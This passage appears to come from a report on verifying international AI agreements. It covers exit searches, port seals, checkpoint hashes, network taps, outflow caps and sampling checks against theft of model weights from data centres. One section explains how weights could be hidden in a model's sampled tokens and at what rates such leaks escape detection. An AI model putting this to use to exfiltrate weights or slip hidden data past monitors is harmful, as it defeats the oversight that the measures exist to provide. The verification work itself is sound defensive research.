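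The quantities also differ. A bomb takes kilograms of nuclear material, so someone stealing a few grams at a time would have to pass the detector many times, and the plant's accounts might also show a loss. Someone carrying a copy of a model has to get through only once, and nothing is missing afterwards.

### Objections to searching staff

Inspectors would need a clear legal power to search people. The United States made this power explicit even for airports, where TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) amended the regulations to specify that screening a person may include body scanners, eight years after TSA began to deploy them. Foreign inspectors would have a weaker claim than TSA to search people, because those people have not chosen to travel. If an AI agreement copied the chemical treaty's allowance for constitutional rules on searches, a state could also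 cite those rules to refuse a search.

Technology has addressed the privacy objection to body scanners better than the other objections. After complaints about a "virtual strip search", Congress required American airport scanners to show a generic outline instead of the passenger's body by June 2013 (GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014)). ProPublica reports that the privacy software seems to have made false alarms more common. Airport officials and advocacy groups told GAO that transgender passengers, people with disabilities and people who wear religious headwear can face extra screening more often because of the scanners.

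Consent is harder, because staff who may have agreed to searches by their employer's guards haven't necessarily agreed to searches by officials of a rival government. An employee who might lose their job for refusing also isn't choosing very freely. An agreement could require operators to write inspection searches into employment contracts in advance and to let anyone who objects work away from the data hall. Inspectors should also have to delete scans and names they don't need, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its inspectors to keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

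The host country may not search diplomats without their consent, so a state could in theory ask an attaché from a friendly embassy to carry out a memory card. The simplest solution is to keep anyone who refuses a search out of the data hall. Inspectors are harder to deal with, because chemical inspectors have a similar personal immunity and a host may fear that one of them will steal the model. They would probably have to leave their own devices outside and agree to go through the same scanner as the staff.

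Many of these objections weaken if the host does the searching and the inspectors only watch. It could work like this:

1. The host's guards run the scanner and carry out any hand searches.
2. The inspectors watch the alarms and the generic outlines, but touch nobody.
3. They draw lots to pick a few more people for a second search.
4. Once a shift, at a time they choose, someone walks through with a hidden test card.

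The fourth step matters because the host owns the machine and could turn down its sensitivity. Routine calibration might not expose this. GAO reports that a screening machine can pass calibration even when it has become worse at detecting things.

This kind of observation has a commercial precedent. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, external auditors may review security camera footage, watch entrances and test how the company disposes of media. But AWS wants to pass its audits, while a guilty state would want its courier to get through. The state's guards could search the courier sloppily in front of the inspectors, who could report this but could not redo the search themselves.

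### Controls nearer the data

Since a memory card is hard to find on a person, it makes sense to stop anyone from copying data onto one. Google removes or disables exposed ports on its machines and locks the remaining ones in firmware, according to *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* (2024). It also monitors storage media for tampering and puts some racks in locked enclosures with alarms. These measures leave a technician with no convenient place to plug in a card. The operator can still unlock a port, so inspectors would want to put their own seals over the ports and check the seals.

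Seals on the storage racks would show whether someone had opened a door to remove a drive, but they wouldn't stop staff from copying or deleting files remotely. Inspectors should also ask how the racks are set up before opening one. Google's systems can wipe sensitive data if a rack-door alarm goes off and a machine is opened, so an inspector who didn't ask first could destroy the evidence.

Inspectors can use cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, to detect changes to the files. The developer could divide a 1-terabyte checkpoint into 1,000 pieces, compute a 32-byte hash of each and file the list with an outside body. The list would be 32 kilobytes and wouldn't reveal the weights. During an inspection, the developer would recompute the hashes of pieces the inspectors choose. If a tenth of the pieces have changed or disappeared, checking 30 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at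 least one of them.

The developer has to file the list of hashes before anyone requests an inspection. Even then, a hash doesn't prove that the file is a model, or the right one. Inspectors would need another test, such as running the file on a sealed machine. Harack and colleagues name fingerprint attestation of models as one possible verification mechanism.

A fingerprint can reveal that a file was deleted but can't restore it. To preserve a copy, the developer could write each major checkpoint to a drive and lock the drive in a safe on its own site, sealed by both sides. The weights would stay on the developer's premises, and nobody could destroy the drive without breaking a seal.

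| Control | Removing a drive | Copying a file | Deleting a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching people at the exit | Likely to catch a drive, less likely to catch a card | Catches only copies that someone carries out | No effect |
| Sealing storage racks | Shows that someone opened the rack | No effect | No effect on deletion by command |
| Locking and sealing ports | No effect | Blocks copying to a card or portable drive, but not over the network | No effect |
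| Filing fingerprints in advance | Shows the loss if no other copy remains on site | No effect, though it could identify a copy found elsewhere | Shows that the file has gone or changed |
| Keeping a copy in a sealed safe | Shows that someone opened the safe | No effect | Preserves the file |

The exit search is the only measure that requires inspecting a person's body or belongings. It adds little while the developer can send the same file out over a fibre connection, so the case for searching people depends on controlling the network first.

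## Measuring outbound network traffic

The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't count a cable as an exit, but a fibre link at an AI site can transfer a whole model off-site in just over a minute. An AI agreement would need rules for finding these links, measuring what leaves through them and, if necessary, limiting it. Limiting outbound data could keep a 1-terabyte model inside an isolated training site for the length of an inspection. At a site that serves users, ordinary traffic is heavy enough to hide a model, so inspectors would also have to check what is being sent.

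### Finding every link

A large data centre has a huge number of internal cables, but inspectors mainly need to monitor the ones that leave the building. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, that there are only a few of these. Everything the site sends has to pass through them, however complicated the network is outside.

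Inspectors could search from both directions. One group would walk around the building and list every duct and cable that enters it. Another would start at the routers that connect the site to the outside world, follow each cable outwards, and make its own list. The two lists should match each other and the telecoms company's plans.

A single cable can contain hundreds of fibres, many of them unused. To check a spare fibre, a technician can send pulses of light into it and time the reflections, which reveals its length and any breaks or joints. FOA's fibre-testing guide, *Testing FTTH PON network*, describes measuring individual fibres this way. If the plans show a fibre ending in a cabinet 400 metres away but it measures 12 kilometres, someone has connected it to something else. Inspectors could then disconnect the spare fibres and seal their ends.

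They would also have to look for copper lines, roof antennas and satellite dishes. Many sites have a separate management network, which engineers use to reach the machines when the main network fails.

### Where the tap sits

A passive tap is a splitter that diverts part of the light in a fibre to a second fibre. FOA's *Optical splitter* gives a typical loss of 3.6 decibels for a two-way split, so each branch receives about 44% of the light. The link keeps working if the receiver still gets enough light. Corning, which makes fibre and taps, tested 400 Gbit/s transceivers (the devices that send and receive the light) with its own splitter, but only on fibres half as long as the transceivers' normal reach. A link already close to its maximum length might fail once tapped.

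An active tap receives the data and retransmits it, so it can enforce a limit. A passive tap can only reveal that the site exceeded one. But if an active tap breaks, the link goes down.

The tap's position also determines whether the data is readable. Operators often encrypt traffic between sites and decrypt it at a gateway inside the building, so a tap can copy this traffic in readable form only on the inner side of the gateway. In his note, Cankaya expects much of the traffic at the building's edge to be readable already, but in a later paper he and his co-authors expect it to be encrypted. Inspectors would have to find out how each site was set up.

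Taps could also go between the racks, where they would reveal more about what the accelerators were computing. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, storing all the traffic there would fill a 1-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds per tap. Inspectors could therefore only sample it. Taps at the edge are much cheaper. Cankaya puts the parts at about $885,000 for a site with 200,000 accelerators, even if its traffic were 100 times what he estimated. That is around 0.01% of the cost of a $9.3 billion data centre, though it excludes the cost of guarding the taps.

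### Counting, recording and reading

Inspectors could measure outgoing traffic in three ways, each more intrusive than the last:

| Method | What inspectors get | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bytes | The volume sent over each link | That too little left to contain a model | A model looks the same as any other data |
| Recording encrypted traffic | A scrambled copy, or hashes of it | Exactly what left, if the operator later supplies the keys | Nobody can read it without the keys |
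| Reading content | The data itself | Whether it matches what the operator declared | It exposes customers' messages and trade secrets |

A full recording of a 100 Gbit/s link running at capacity for eight days would take up 8.6 petabytes, enough to fill 86 of the 100-terabyte drives that data centres use. If the inspectors keep only hashes, the operator has to store the data instead.

The operator normally holds the encryption keys and can hand them over once the connections have ended. But some hardware hides its keys even from its owner, and Cankaya expects this to become more common in Nvidia's systems.

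A guilty operator could also encrypt the weights before sending them. Inspectors who removed the network's own encryption would then find only random-looking bytes. An agreement would therefore have to require the operator to explain all outgoing data, and any unexplained block would have to count as a possible violation.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The time a transfer takes is

time = size / rate.

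Sending a 1-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) out of a facility takes 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s.

Suppose an AI agreement copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, with up to 108 hours before access and 84 hours of inspection. To prevent anyone from sending out the full 8-trillion-bit model during those 192 hours, the site would have to keep its total outbound traffic below 8 trillion bits divided by 691,200 seconds, or about 11.6 Mbit/s.

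| Total outflow | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 32 Mbit/s | 69 hours |
| 11.6 Mbit/s | 192 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

The cap has to apply to all links together, because ten links at 2 Mbit/s each would exceed it. The cap also depends on the size of the file, and falls to 5.8 Mbit/s if the developer compresses the model to half a terabyte. A total allowance for the whole inspection would be more practical than a constant speed limit, because it would let an honest site send a large file occasionally.

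The cap only delays a transfer, because an operator that has sent 90% of a model by the time the inspectors leave can send the rest the same day.

### An isolated training site

A site that only trains models doesn't need to send out much data. Engineers may need logs, error reports and a way to control the machines remotely. If counters on the site's network links show that 50 gigabytes left in 192 hours, a 1-terabyte model can't have left over those links. Inspectors can establish this without reading any of the data, as long as they found every link and the counters are accurate.

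They can't rule out the loss of something smaller, because fifty gigabytes is enough for the training code, a small model or the encryption key to a backup stored elsewhere.

Incoming data also creates some outgoing traffic, because the receiving computer confirms what has arrived. These confirmations can equal about 1% of the incoming rate. A site downloading training data at 10 Gbit/s might therefore send 100 Mbit/s, well above the cap, without sending any files. The simplest solution is to load the data before the cap starts or pause the download.

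The cap would not work for a training run spread over several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates to the model's weights. A full set of updates can be as large as the model, so for a 1-terabyte model the cap would allow one exchange every eight days. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, but probably not enough to train normally at 11.6 Mbit/s.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving groups of, say, 128 accelerators fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. The groups could still answer users' questions in text, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run. This arrangement requires physical access to the hardware but not access to the operator's code.

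### A site that serves users

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a site sends out a million tokens a second at four bytes each, its outbound traffic is 32 Mbit/s, enough to carry a terabyte in about 69 hours. The 11.6 Mbit/s cap would force the site to stop serving almost two-thirds of its users.

Real services use far more bandwidth because many send each token separately, with labels and formatting. Cankaya estimates that this takes about 250 bytes per token. The same million tokens per second then need 2 Gbit/s, which is enough to carry a terabyte in 67 minutes. For a site with 200,000 accelerators, he estimates about 600 Gbit/s. An operator who diverted 1% of that capacity could copy out a one-terabyte model in 22 minutes.

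Byte counts still help if inspectors compare them with other records. Suppose customers are billed for a million tokens a second, which should produce 2 Gbit/s of outbound traffic, but the counters record 5 Gbit/s. The operator then has to explain the extra 3 Gbit/s. A 1% discrepancy would be much easier to explain away, but 1% of 2 Gbit/s is 20 Mbit/s, which is enough to send a terabyte in 111 hours. Byte counts at a busy serving site can therefore expose a fast transfer, but they can't rule out one slow enough to fall within normal discrepancies.

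### Hiding data in the answers

An operator could also hide a model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. An operator who controls that choice can encode a message in the tokens.

Inspectors can make this harder by requiring the operator to use random numbers that the inspectors can reproduce. They then run the same question through the same model and check that the same tokens come out. Small rounding differences between machines mean the match won't always be exact, but this leaves the operator only a little freedom. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this on four open models. For one, less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hiding data remained. The paper calculates that copying out a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days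 instead of about one.

That may still be too fast at the largest sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak. A site with 200,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 Mbit/s, or a terabyte in under three days. This worst case assumes that every accelerator is fully occupied and that the operator controls every answer. At a site producing a million tokens a second, leaking a terabyte would take two and a half years. Operators could reduce the leak rate further by making their calculations exactly repeatable.

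The newest test, from *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), lets inspectors decide after every response whether to raise an alarm, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. It quickly caught senders that ignored the agreed random numbers. Some senders that worked around those numbers, leaking a few hundredths of a bit per token, escaped detection for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte would take more than eight years at a million tokens a second, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens.

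### The low-trust verification design

Recomputing answers requires the model, the users' questions and a computer that both sides believe. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, proposes a way to do this between rival governments that don't trust each other's chips. It works like this:

1. **Commit.** Taps on the links hash small groups of data packets and sign the hashes. Only the hashes go to the other government.
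2. **Store.** The operator keeps the original data, along with a list of what each part contains.
3. **Challenge.** Later, the other government picks some of the hashes at random.
4. **Disclose.** The operator puts the matching data into a sealed computer room on its own site. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check.
5. **Recompute.** At least three separate sets of computers in the room repeat the calculation. The operator trusts one of them, the other government trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
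6. **Compare.** If they agree, the room releases a short verdict and nothing else. If they disagree, no verdict leaves and an investigation starts.

The operator has to commit to its traffic before it knows which parts it will have to explain. Sampling works as it does for counting accelerators. If 3,000 random records all pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the records are false.

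Random checks can give reassurance about how the site is used in general, but they could easily miss a single stolen model, which is a tiny share of the traffic. At 600 Gbit/s, a site sends out almost 52,000 terabytes in 192 hours. To have a 95% chance of selecting any part of one illicit terabyte, inspectors would need to check about 155,000 records, assuming all records are the same size. Random checks therefore work best alongside a search for unusual traffic.

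A simplified version of the design is called "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides is optical fibre. Every signal that crosses it passes through a splitter, which gives each government its own copy to process on its own computers. A splitter has no electronics to tamper with, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. This avoids a problem in nuclear arms control, where, according to the working draft, three decades of research produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

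*The Glass Perimeter* hashes each answer separately. The working draft instead cuts the traffic into arbitrary slices, because a tap that recognises complete answers would need more complicated and less trustworthy hardware.

When a check fails, it may be hard to tell why. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. One commenter on the draft argued that a cheater could hide among false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. The draft leaves the procedure for investigating a mismatch to future negotiators. One option is to send a team, so a failed check could trigger a challenge inspection.

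Another commenter doubted that operators could make all their software exactly repeatable. Cankaya replied that the software for answering users is mostly repeatable already. The commenter agreed but said that training software is still harder to make repeatable. The draft's design is therefore closer to working at a serving site than at a training site. Simple byte counts are most useful at training sites.

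### What exists by late 2026

The basic components for tapping network links exist. Germany's main stock exchange used 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and manufacturers sell splitters in large numbers. These examples show that taps can handle fast links where traders have an incentive to hide what they do, but not that a tap would withstand a government that controls the building.

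The complete system is much less mature. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that hashes traffic, rewrites parts of packets that could carry hidden messages, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides help choose the random numbers it uses, so neither can hide a message in them. They have only simulated the gateway, and the simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 1/15,000 of the traffic estimated for a site with 200,000 accelerators. Other engineers have built a device that rewrites packets at full speed, but they designed it for settings where everyone trusts its owner.

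Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people met in Berkeley to plan small demonstrations. He describes the field as tiny and short of skilled people and money. He also did much of the detailed work on these taps, so the favourable cost estimates need independent checking. His traffic figures are extrapolations because he had no data on what large AI sites send.

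### Objections to taps

A government may fear that a rival will use its network tap to steal the data passing through it. Under the low-trust design, a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the rival. The operator can compute the same hashes and check that the copy contains nothing else. A rival could still guess the contents of a message, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match, so each hash has to cover enough mixed data to make guessing impractical. The sealed room is a bigger risk, because the rival's computers handle the weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter.

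**Customer secrecy.** Byte counts reveal little about individual customers, though they show how busy the service is. The low-trust design requires the operator to store every conversation so that inspectors can challenge it later, so a company couldn't keep a promise to delete customers' messages immediately. An agreement could limit storage to a few weeks, but then inspectors couldn't recheck older traffic with better software.

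Installing a tap interrupts service on a link because technicians have to unplug the fibre to insert a splitter. A site with several links can fit the splitters one at a time and move its traffic to the other links. A broken active tap is more serious. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 accelerators earns $100,000 a day, so its owner would want a spare tap. An outflow cap would interrupt a busy service far more than any tap, and a rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on unreasonably hampering operations would probably forbid capping such a service.

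A single hidden fibre would make the taps on all the known links almost worthless. Radio links are also a threat, but their speeds vary enormously. Cankaya found that the fastest accidental radio emissions from computers in laboratory tests carried about 1,000 bits a second over 3 metres. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take about 250 years, compared with 2.2 hours for a purpose-built transmitter at 1 Gbit/s. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced hardware inspections, with parts costing less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. Jamming would be harder to justify on a shared campus, where it could disrupt the neighbours. None of these measures would reveal a buried fibre, so inspectors would still have to search the building.

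The hardest objection to answer in a challenge inspection is that data may have been transferred before monitoring began. If inspectors take up to 48 hours to reach the site after the state learns its location, a 100 Gbit/s link could carry about 2,160 terabytes before they fit a tap, and the tap would not record any of that traffic.

The best remedy is to install taps at declared sites in advance. Without them, inspectors could ask for the traffic counts that routers and telecoms companies already keep. If a telecoms company records the average flow every five minutes, a terabyte sent within one of those periods would raise the average by about 27 Gbit/s. That would stand out at an isolated training site, but at a site that normally sends 600 Gbit/s it would be a rise of only about 4%. A state could also order the company to alter its records, and an operator that owned its fibre all the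 way to another site might hold the only records of that traffic.
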